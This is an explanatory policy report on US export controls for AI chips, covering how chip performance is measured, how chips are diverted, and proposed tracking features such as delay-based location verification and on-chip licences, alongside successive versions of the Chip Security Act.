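# Tracking features on low-cost chips, and what cheap chips mean for export controls

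## Chip export controls and the range of chips they face

Export controls are laws that limit what companies may sell abroad, to whom and for what purpose. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, mainly to keep the fastest ones out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on applications and investigates breaches. Its officials generally don't know where a chip is once it has shipped. Some legislators and researchers therefore want exported chips to report their location, and the Chip Security Act, first introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require it. Such a feature costs very little relative to a $30,000 server processor, but it could cost more than a $5 microchip.

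### Export licences

An export licence is a government's permission to sell a particular item to a particular buyer in a particular place, usually for a stated use. Most goods don't need one. BIS lists those that might in the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of item a classification number and ties each number to a set of destinations. Fast AI chips fall under number 3A090. A seller looks up the chip and the destination, and applies for a licence if the combination requires one. The requirement still applies after the chip's first sale, because BIS also regulates "reexports" from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, so a reseller in Malaysia can break American law even if it never deals with an American.

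Chips that need an export licence can still be sold abroad if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves. BIS reviews some applications under a presumption of denial, which means it nearly always refuses, and others case by case. In January 2026 it switched from presumed denial to case-by-case review for exports to China of the Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip one generation behind the newest, and chips of similar or lower performance. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) requires the exporter to show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that shipments to China and Macau stay at or below half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample before the chips leave. BIS expected about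 100 extra applications a year. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) doubt that anyone can audit these promises well once the chips are in China.

The original reason for the controls was military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) said China was putting vast resources into modernising its defences, partly through "military-civil fusion", a policy of drawing civilian industry into military development. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists more dangers, including AI-assisted work on weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the purpose more broadly still, as limiting the computing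 power Chinese companies can use to build the most advanced AI models for military and civilian use. How much cheap chips matter depends on the purpose, since a small processor in a camera hardly counts if the aim is to slow the training of the largest models, but the same processor in a drone might count if the aim is to weaken an army.

According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 sellers needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one for any customer, anywhere, headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) dates this headquarters test to November 2023. The rule of November 2026 added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that require a licence, because BIS sees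 a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted elsewhere. Companies with American parents can still receive chips in these five countries without a licence if the seller files reports. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS had never enforced.

### How the law measures a chip

BIS draws the line with two numbers. The main one is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed:

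TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI software consists largely of this step. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so datasheet speeds usually include the doubling already. The bit length is the size of the input numbers. Chips tend to work twice as fast on numbers half as long, and multiplying by bit length cancels that advantage. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's score differs between bit lengths, the highest score counts.

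The other number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the area of logic made with modern three-dimensional transistors. The thresholds appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprints 3A090 in full. Paragraph a covers a chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or one with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Paragraph b covers a lower band of chips, with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. BIS has changed these thresholds since 2022, but Morrison Foerster's list of the changes made in November 2026 includes no new performance threshold for 3A090.

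The H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, is the usual yardstick for AI computing. Nvidia's specification for the server version gives 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that speed relies on "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, which is half as high, at 989.5 trillion. Multiplying 989.5 by 16, for the 16-bit operations, gives a TPP of about 15,830. The chip measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. Both figures are more than three times the limits in paragraph a. The TPP figure can be roughly checked against the November 2026 rule, which uses a quantity of 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch equated this quantity with about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 TPP each.

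The calculation for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, takes one more step because Nvidia advertises its speed on 4-bit numbers, which is 3,352 trillion operations per second with sparsity. Halving that to remove the effect of sparsity gives 1,676, and multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of 6,704. Dividing by the chip's area of 750 square millimetres gives a density of 8.9. Anyone can buy this card for a home computer, yet its TPP is well over the 4,800 threshold and a little over two-fifths of the H100's.

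Density matters because a designer could otherwise avoid the TPP limit by dividing a chip into smaller ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the limit of 4,800, but it would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would still fall under paragraph a. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 fall under neither paragraph, whatever their density. A tenth of an H100 would have a TPP of 1,583. Many ordinary chips are about that fast, and 3A090 does not cover them, however many a buyer collects.

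### Chips "designed or marketed" for data centres

Whether a chip needs a licence can also depend on its intended use. A note to 3A090 exempts any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". By the same arithmetic, the RTX 5080, the next gaming card down from the 5090, has a TPP of about 3,600 and a density of about 9.5. A server chip with those numbers would fall under paragraph a, but the 5080 needs no licence under 3A090 because Nvidia designed it and sells it for games.

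The exemption ends at 4,800, and a gaming card at or above that level becomes a controlled chip like any other, though with an easier route to export. The RTX 5090 can qualify for Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), a licence exception that lets a sale go ahead without a licence if the exporter meets set conditions. For sales to China, the exporter notifies BIS beforehand and BIS can object. BIS created NAC and the exemption for consumer chips in its 2023 revision, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) names two exceptions that the November 2026 rule removed, and NAC is not one of them.

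The weakness of this arrangement is that the same silicon can be exported freely or restricted depending on the product its maker builds around it and the customers the maker advertises to. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), nonetheless recommends keeping the distinction for now. Chip designers are good at building products that land just outside a technical definition, and IAPS knew of no purely technical test that they couldn't design around. Nvidia's driver licence forbids using its gaming cards in data centres, but buyers can ignore that term, and IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops refitting gaming cards for AI work.

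For some chips, BIS requires more than the maker's own statement. A factory or packaging company that ships an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip belongs in paragraph a and is meant for data centres, unless it can show otherwise. It can show this with a datasheet from a BIS-approved designer or, in some cases, a finding that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers based in certain countries. The presumption applies only to chips made with advanced processes, so it does not cover ordinary microchips.

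### Diversion

Diversion is the movement of a legally sold chip to a country, owner or use that export rules forbid. Usually, a reseller in a third country buys the chip lawfully, and it then passes through one or more shell companies before being shipped to the real customer. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, and installed them in a local data centre long enough to satisfy inspectors before sending them to China.

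Exporters check their customers against the Entity List, BIS's roster of restricted organisations, but smugglers can get around it by setting up a new shell company. This costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, whereas investigators may need years to expose the company and put it on the list. CNAS attributes much of the problem to exporters and officials being unable to tell reliably who holds a chip after export, and it proposes building location checks into chips as one remedy.

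Chips can be diverted without being shipped anywhere. Since November 2026, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it uses controlled chips to supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster points out that this rule covers a change of use after the original export. An operator in Thailand could therefore put its chips to a forbidden use by signing a new customer. Even accurate location tracking would not detect this, because the chips would still be in Thailand.

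### Four classes of chip

The most expensive chips relevant to these controls cost tens of thousands of times as much as the cheapest. The chips fall roughly into four classes. The prices below are approximate, because Nvidia publishes no price list for data-centre chips and large buyers negotiate. Prices for gaming cards are launch prices, and shops often charge more. The sales figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

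| Class | Examples | Price of one unit | Units sold a year | Position under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data-centre chips | Nvidia's Blackwell generation | $30,000 to $40,000 | Millions | Paragraph a; presumption of denial for China |
| Older or cut-down data-centre chips | H100, H200, H20 | $12,000 to $30,000 | Hundreds of thousands or more | H100 and H200 in paragraph a; case-by-case review possible for China |
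| Gaming cards | RTX 5080, RTX 5090 | $300 to $2,000 | Tens of millions | Exempt below a TPP of 4,800; NAC available above it |
| Small AI modules and ordinary microchips | Nvidia Jetson boards; microcontrollers | $250 to $3,500 for a module; cents to about $5 for a microcontroller | Tens of billions of microcontrollers; far fewer modules | Outside it |

The price range for new data-centre chips comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who gave it for Blackwell in March 2024. Buyers usually install these chips by the thousand in a fairly small number of large buildings, which makes the chips the easiest class to count.

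Older and cut-down chips can still be powerful. The H200 matches the H100 in TPP and carries more memory. Nvidia built the H20 to be slow enough for sale in China. Its published speed gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, and press reports in 2024 put its price at $12,000 to $15,000. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 policy would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year.

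According to IAPS, high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. The figures above show a similar gap. The RTX 5090 gives about 3.4 units of TPP per dollar at its launch price of $1,999, while an H100 at $30,000 gives about 0.5. But theoretical performance overstates the gaming card's value for large training runs, which depend heavily on memory and the links between chips. Ordinary shops also sell these cards to millions of households, so no one has a list of who owns them.

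The last class is mixed. Small AI modules are low-power computers with an AI processor on board, which manufacturers put in robots, cameras and drones. The developer kit for Nvidia's cheapest current line, the Jetson Orin Nano, dropped to $249 in December 2024. Its most powerful line, the Jetson Thor, launched at $3,499 with a TPP of about 4,140, or 86% of the level at which the exemption for chips outside data centres ends. Ordinary microcontrollers, the chips that run washing machines and car windows, are many orders of magnitude slower and often cost less than a dollar.

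Suppose a tracking feature added one dollar to the cost of making a chip. That dollar is about 0.003% of the price of a $30,000 processor, 0.05% of the price of a $2,000 gaming card, and 0.4% of the price of a $249 module, but it would double the price of a one-dollar microcontroller. How cheap must a tracking feature be to make sense on each class of chip? And do the cheaper classes add enough to what an adversary can do with AI or weapons to be worth tracking?

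## How tracking and governance features work, and what they need from a chip

How much a tracking feature adds to a chip's cost depends on what the chip already contains. The method researchers discuss most requires a secret key, software that the owner can't rewrite, and an internet connection. Recent data-centre chips have all three, so adding the feature to them mostly requires new software. Features that limit what a chip can do would require more, including new circuits in some designs.

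### Timing a chip's reply

Satellite positioning may seem the obvious way to find a chip. GPS is usually accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but its signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the cost of faking them as low as about $200. IAPS prefers delay-based location verification, which bounds a chip's distance from a known computer by timing its answer to a question. It works like this:

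1. The maker puts a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate with a matching public key. The secret key makes digital signatures, and the public key can only check them.
2. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
4. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to check that the right chip signed.
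5. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The signature is a form of attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Without attestation, any computer near the server could answer for a chip that was somewhere else. The number is random so that the chip can't sign it in advance.

Most AI processors can't run this exchange alone. In an anonymous technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven professors, the server's central processor (CPU) handles the connection and passes on messages that the AI chip has signed. The CPU must not be able to copy the chip's key, or it could sign for a chip that was no longer there.

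The distance calculation is short. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and the signal has to travel to the chip and back:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server, and each additional millisecond adds 100 km to that limit. Suppose a buyer declares that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark server there gets a signed reply in 10 milliseconds. The chip is not in China, because the Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away and the mainland is further. It could be in Malaysia or on Sumatra, and this one measurement isn't enough to determine which.

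Indirect cable routes, router delays and the time the chip takes to sign all lengthen the round trip, so the true distance is normally well below the limit. If the same chip in Singapore took 40 milliseconds to reply, the limit would be 4,000 km, a radius that takes in much of China, but the slow reply would not be evidence that the chip was in China. The formula assumes that the signal travels by fibre. A verifier could avoid that assumption by using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, and the 10-millisecond reply would still put the chip within 1,500 km.

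These physical limits are often too loose. The anonymous outline proposes that landmark servers first time messages to one another over known distances, then fit a curve that about 95% of the observed pairs fall below. The curve gives a smaller maximum distance for the same delay, but is wrong about one time in 20. Each server times the chip's reply around 20 times and keeps the fastest result, since congestion can only slow a message. The chip should then lie where the circles drawn around several servers overlap. The outline cites a European test with 80 landmark servers that had a median error under 100 km, and an American one with 450 servers and similar precision. IAPS gives a wider range, from about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the network.

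An error of 100 km hardly matters in Singapore, but it could matter in Taiwan, where the strait between the main island and mainland China is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. Given the physical limit on signal speed, a server on Taiwan's west coast would need a reply in under 1.3 milliseconds to rule out that a chip is on the mainland. The outline recommends especially dense coverage there and near the border between North and South Korea.

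Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method has already worked in a basic form on the H100. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration used servers from Google's ordinary cloud service, so a verifier might not have to build its own network.

### What a reply leaves open

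A chip can respond only when it is powered on and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald warn that the method therefore can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. This gap is serious because smugglers typically divert chips in transit, according to Transformer. The verifier would notice later, if at all, when a chip failed to appear where the buyer had said it would be.

A chip that doesn't answer may be in China, but it may also be broken, in a warehouse, or behind a firewall. Firewalls commonly block such messages, so even an honest owner has to change settings before the check can work. Under the outline, owners would report when they resell or retire a chip, and a chip would be flagged only after suspicious readings over hours or days.

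A determined operator can falsify the timings, and so can anyone who takes over a landmark server. Adding delay is much easier than removing it, but it only enlarges the circle within which the chip could be. This can hide a chip's location, but it can't make a chip in China appear to be in Singapore. Making a distant chip look close takes specialised infrastructure or a stolen key, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider protecting the key the main security issue. A fast signed reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby if the adversary is an ordinary smuggler, and weaker evidence if it is a government.

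IAPS expects that a central register of chips and their declared locations would make large-scale faking impractical for most non-state actors. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, although they think any single check can be evaded. Their rating seems fair for chips already running in a data centre, but generous for chips that have not yet reached one.

### Nvidia's location software

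Nvidia already offers software that records where its chips are. The company announced it in December 2025 and later released it as Fleet Intelligence, free to those who own, operate or rent its data-centre chips. Customers install a small program, called an agent, on each server. It collects readings such as temperature, power use, errors and firmware versions, and sends them to an Nvidia cloud service, where the customer can view the whole fleet. In its original announcement, Nvidia described the software as opt-in and read-only, and said its processors contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

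Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation. Every day, or on request, the chip measures its own firmware and signs the result, and an Nvidia server compares this with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia supports this check only on its Blackwell chips and their successors, Vera Rubin. The service can monitor older chips too. The release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* record the addition of the A100 and L40 in version 1.4, but through version 1.9 they mention no attestation for any older generation. The H200, which BIS may now approve for China, can therefore appear in a customer's inventory, but without the signed proof of identity that a Blackwell chip gives.

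How the software establishes location is less clear. TRT World's December 2025 article *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* cites an Nvidia official as saying that the software would estimate location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's own documents describe something simpler. In the *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* for version 1.1, customers manually sorted their machines into "compute zones", each representing a data centre, state or country. The agent has assigned the zones itself since version 1.4.1, and customers have been able to request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature since version 1.5. The release notes don't mention a timing check. The signature proves that the report came from Nvidia and hasn't been altered since, but it doesn't make the reported location more reliable.

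Customers could at first decline to install the software, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it was unlikely to work as a control on smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a Bloomberg report that, as of November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia must enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would also require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies are to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them.

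The software covered just over 100,000 data-centre chips at that point. Nvidia sells millions a year, so this is a small share even of recent sales. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for customers who don't comply. The requirement doesn't apply to a shell company that buys servers from a reseller and never claims to be a cloud provider.

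### Licences, counters and off-switches

Fleet Intelligence can't disable a chip, but some researchers want chips that stop working, or slow down, unless somebody keeps authorising them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call this offline licensing. A renewable licence is a signed message that lets a chip run for a set time or number of operations, and the owner has to get a new one before it runs out. In one version, from RAND researchers, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Intel already sells processor functions in a similar way, under the name Intel On Demand.

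A licence would also make it harder for smugglers to evade location checks by not responding. Without a penalty, an owner can simply ignore a check. If the authority renewed licences only for chips that passed, a smuggled chip that never responded would stop working when its licence expired. IAPS compares this "region locking" to printer cartridges that work only in the part of the world where the manufacturer sold them.

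Usage counters record how much work a chip has done. They could supply reports to a regulator, or draw down a licence for a limited amount of computation. The H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips, and Ansari considers these counters the cheapest place to start. They are also the least secure, because Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. A more secure design puts a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, inside an enclosure that erases its secrets if someone opens it. Ansari points out that nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

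*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a small circuit that combines the counter and the licence and is repeated thousands of times across the chip. Each copy, called a "security block", controls a simple but essential piece of logic, such as a switch that routes data left or right. The block stores a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a random number, which the owner forwards to the authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Each operation subtracts one, and at zero the block shuts down the logic it controls.

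For example, if a licence added 10<sup>14</sup> operations and the block performed 10<sup>9</sup> a second, the licence would last 10<sup>5</sup> seconds, or a little over a day. The owner couldn't reuse an old licence, because the block is very unlikely to produce the same random number twice. Each number has 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> values.

The design defaults to "off" because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is disconnected or shielded. Attackers usually need to find only one weakness in a computer system, but because this design repeats the block, they would have to defeat most of the copies without damaging the logic beside them, and then do the same on every other chip. The main design also stores no secrets, because a block only checks signatures and can do that with a public key, which the manufacturer wires permanently into the circuit.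 Petrie estimates fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, so even 10,000 blocks would occupy less than 1% of an H100.

Ansari doubts that estimate. Payment cards and similar devices devote much of their circuitry to defences against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage, and 40,000 transistors leave little room for such defences. The objection is only partly convincing for Petrie's main design. Attackers measure power use to recover a secret key, which these blocks don't hold, but they can still disturb the voltage to make a block skip its check, and a circuit that detects this would take up extra space. Petrie also expects attackers to target the authoriser. If they stole the signing key, they could license every chip that relied on it, and if they destroyed all its copies, they could permanently disable those chips. Petrie therefore suggests keeping backups in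 several places and requiring several parties to approve each use of the key.

Ansari rates the readiness of such features on four levels: currently deployable; near-term, for features that need engineering work but pose no unsolved research problem; requires research and development (R&D), for plausible ideas that lack a working prototype; and speculative. The table shows each feature's rating and what the feature needs from a chip.

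| Feature | Key | Firmware | Connection | Tamper resistance | Readiness (Ansari) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location verification | Secret key that the owner can't copy | Signed | Live, with a landmark server fairly near | Enough to protect the key | Near-term; requires R&D if built into hardware with strong tamper resistance |
| Usage counter | Secret key to sign the readings | Signed, or a separate processor | Occasional | High | Requires R&D |
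| Renewable licence enforced by the chip | Public key to check licences | Signed | Occasional | High | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switch | Public key wired into each block | Blocks don't rely on it | Occasional; someone can carry licences by hand | Comes from thousands of copies | Requires R&D |

Signed firmware is low-level software that must carry the maker's signature before the chip will run it. Without this requirement, an owner could load a version that skipped the licence check or misreported the counter. A licence needs only an occasional connection because a delay of a few hours does no harm, whereas a location check depends on timing measured in milliseconds.

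Tamper resistance is the hardest part to supply, because the chip's owner may be the attacker. Ansari argues it doesn't have to be perfect. It should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminal groups, and ensure that tampering by a government leaves traces an inspector could find. A government laboratory could probably break into a single chip, but doing the same to thousands would be impractical.

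These features would also take years to spread. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough of the chips in use. If a large chip designer started at the end of 2026, that would happen between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari also rates remote disablement as politically speculative, because countries that import chips are unlikely to accept a foreign off-switch.

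### Which chips already have the parts

The parts in the table are common in expensive chips and patchy in cheap ones.

| Class of chip | Protected key | Signed firmware | Network connection | Tamper resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data-centre chips (Blackwell, Vera Rubin) | Yes, and Nvidia's software uses it for attestation | Yes | Usually permanent and fast | Limited |
| Older data-centre chips (H100, H200) | Yes, but Fleet Intelligence does not use it | Yes | Usually permanent and fast | Limited |
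| Gaming cards | Probably in recent cards, but Nvidia offers no attestation for them | Yes, for important functions | Home or office internet, often switched off | Little |
| Small AI modules (Jetson) | Space for keys, which the product maker fills | Available, but the product maker can leave the check off | Varies; often wireless, sometimes none | Little |
| Ordinary microcontrollers | In some models | In some models | Often none | Usually none |

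Nvidia writes keys into the H100 during manufacture by blowing microscopic fuses, and the chip checks the signature on its firmware whenever it starts. Nvidia added these features for commercial reasons, so that customers could run confidential work on rented machines. They are marked "limited" in the last column because they were built for that purpose. As Ansari notes, they protect one customer's data from others, but not the processor from an owner with laboratory tools.

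Gaming cards are closer to supporting attestation than their price suggests. For about a decade, Nvidia's cards have run certain firmware only if the company has signed it. The RTX 5090 also shares its chip design with a professional card, the RTX PRO 6000, and Nvidia lists secure boot and confidential computing among the features of that card's server edition. The gaming card's chip therefore probably has room for a suitable key, though Nvidia doesn't offer attestation on it and Fleet Intelligence supports only data-centre chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a maker might want to monitor such cards to enforce its own terms, such as Nvidia's ban on using them in data centres.

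The difficulty with small AI modules is who controls the keys. A Jetson module can check signatures when it starts, but the company that builds the robot or camera around it chooses the key and decides whether to turn the check on. A tracking scheme would need many such companies to cooperate, or Nvidia would have to install and manage keys itself.

Network connections are a further problem for the cheaper classes. A mobile network often adds 30 milliseconds or more to a round trip, and each millisecond adds 100 km to the distance limit, so the limit grows by 3,000 km or more. Delay-based verification would often be too imprecise to distinguish one country from its neighbours for a module in a drone or a delivery robot, even if the security parts cost nothing, and it would not work at all for a drone that operates offline.

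Some microcontrollers for connected products have secure boot and protected key storage, while the cheapest have neither. Ansari cites researchers who keep finding flaws in such protections on small devices. A microcontroller in a washing machine may also never join a network, so a passive tag that a scanner reads at close range may be the only practical marker for it.

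## Four positions on tracking and on cheap chips

Expensive chips already contain most of what a location check needs, but cheap ones often don't. People draw different conclusions from this. Some want tracking on every chip above the legal performance threshold, including a $2,000 gaming card. Others would require it only on data centre chips. Nvidia and the main American chip trade association have argued against any mandate. A few academics think the threshold has already failed because Chinese developers do good work with chips that can be sold to them legally, so finding the illegally sold ones would change little.

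Much of the dispute has been about one bill, the Chip Security Act. Its lead sponsor began with the widest of these scopes but within four months had drafted a version that covered only data-centre chips.

### Every controlled chip

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours a hard line on China, lists six other original cosponsors, three from each party, and a companion Senate bill led by Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican.

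The main provision of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would require the Secretary of Commerce, within 180 days of enactment, to mandate location verification on every "covered integrated circuit product" before it is exported or moved between or within foreign countries. The bill defined these products by export classification: 3A090 for chips, 4A090 for computers and assemblies that contain them, and a few related numbers. It had no exception for consumer goods.

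Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card would therefore have needed location verification, but an RTX 5080, a Jetson module or a microcontroller would not. Even the widest version of the bill left out most cheap chips and covered only the very top of the consumer range.

The sponsors wrote at the start of the bill that they wanted to protect exported chips from diversion and theft, improve compliance with export law, and help allied countries guard their hardware. They also expected tracking to allow looser controls in some places, with "streamlined and larger shipments" to more partner countries. This may be their best argument, because if BIS could check that a particular data centre in Malaysia still had its chips, it would have less reason to treat the whole country as a risk.

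Other supporters put the case more bluntly. In a press release from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said the Act would make it harder to steal from the United States and would protect American jobs. Eastland's December 2026 Bloomberg report quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, as saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Warren was describing the Chip Security Act, so she probably meant advanced AI chips. Taken literally, her statement would include the chip in a washing machine, which goes well beyond the 2025 bill.

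These statements are about smuggling in general and don't single out gaming cards, but there is a reasonable case for tracking them too. The performance line is supposed to mark the chips that matter, and the RTX 5090 is above it. If only data-centre chips reported their location, smugglers would have a reason to switch to cards that didn't. Five RTX 5090s have a combined TPP of about 33,500, slightly more than two H100s, and cost about $10,000 at launch prices, compared with roughly $60,000 for the H100s. This comparison makes the gaming cards look better than they are, but a buyer who can't get H100s may accept their limits.

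Gaming cards are hard to track in practice because they sit in millions of homes, are often switched off, and may be resold several times on second-hand websites. A regulator that tracked them would find many cards not reporting for innocent reasons, and would have to pick out the smuggled ones among them.

The 2025 bill would also require Commerce to study, within a year, mechanisms other than location tracking. These include "workload verification", which means checking what sort of computation a chip is doing, and ways to change how a chip functions if someone has acquired it illegally. The licences and off-switches that researchers have proposed would fit that description. If Commerce judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have to require them within two years of finishing the study. This part of the bill attracted less attention than location tracking, but it made it harder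 to defend the bill against the charge that Washington wanted a way to switch off other people's computers.

### Data-centre chips only

By the end of August 2025 there was a much narrower draft of the bill, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which was proposed as an addition to that year's defence bill. It exempted chips not marketed for AI data centres, doubled the deadline to a year, and no longer asked Commerce to study ways of changing how a smuggled chip works. The draft was unfinished, and its record-keeping passage still contained a drafter's bracketed question about what record Commerce was supposed to keep.

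The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. On 28 June, Huizenga filed another version for the 2027 defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The table compares the June version with the two from 2025.

| | Bill of May 2025 | Draft of August 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
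|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Everything in 3A090 and related classes, including gaming cards above the line | The same classes, but only products marketed for AI data centres | The same or similar classes, but only products designed or marketed for data centres; no central processors or network switches |
| Purpose of the mechanism | To verify location | To permit location verification | To verify whether a product has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", such as China |
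| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Changes to hardware | No limit | Commerce need not require location verification based in hardware | Commerce need not require location verification that involves physical changes to hardware |
| Cost study | Only for later additions | Only for later additions | Before the first requirement, and again for later additions |
| Waiver | None | Available if foreign chips still undermine the Act after Commerce extends American rules to them | Available on competitiveness and security grounds, if other powers have failed to deal with foreign chips |

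The June amendment, which people call a tracking bill, could be carried out without any chip reporting its location. Commerce could accept a timed exchange with a landmark server, but it could also accept periodic inspections, or a periodic statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. If it kept secure control of its processors, an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might only have to count them and sign a form. Commerce could require more of a little-known company nearby, because the amendment allows requirements to vary by region and by company. This flexibility would keep costs down for the largest buyers, but it would also make the law's effect depend heavily on which mechanisms Commerce chose.

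Huizenga's exemption for gaming cards has no upper limit, while the one in existing export law ends at a TPP of 4,800. The RTX 5090 would remain a controlled chip but would not need a security mechanism, although the server edition of the RTX PRO 6000, which uses the same chip design, would need one. A future card as fast as an H100 would also be exempt from the tracking rules, as long as Nvidia sold it for games.

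The amendment gives only limited protection against hardware changes. It says that nothing in it directs Commerce to mandate location verification requiring physical changes, or to require a kill switch or "geofencing", which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. But it doesn't clearly forbid Commerce from doing these things under its other powers. The limit to data-centre chips is firmer, because it is also part of the definition of a covered product.

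Under the amendment, Commerce would consider costs much earlier than under the original bill. It would begin a study on the day of enactment, analyse the potential costs of possible mechanisms, and recommend a set that is technically feasible and cost-effective. If the amendment became law on 15 December 2026, the report would be due in mid-July 2027, proposed rules in mid-September and final rules by mid-December. Later studies would also cover any loss of performance, any new security weaknesses, and the cost to an adversary of defeating each mechanism on a large scale. That last estimate would be useful because even an inexpensive feature is poor value if it costs little to defeat.

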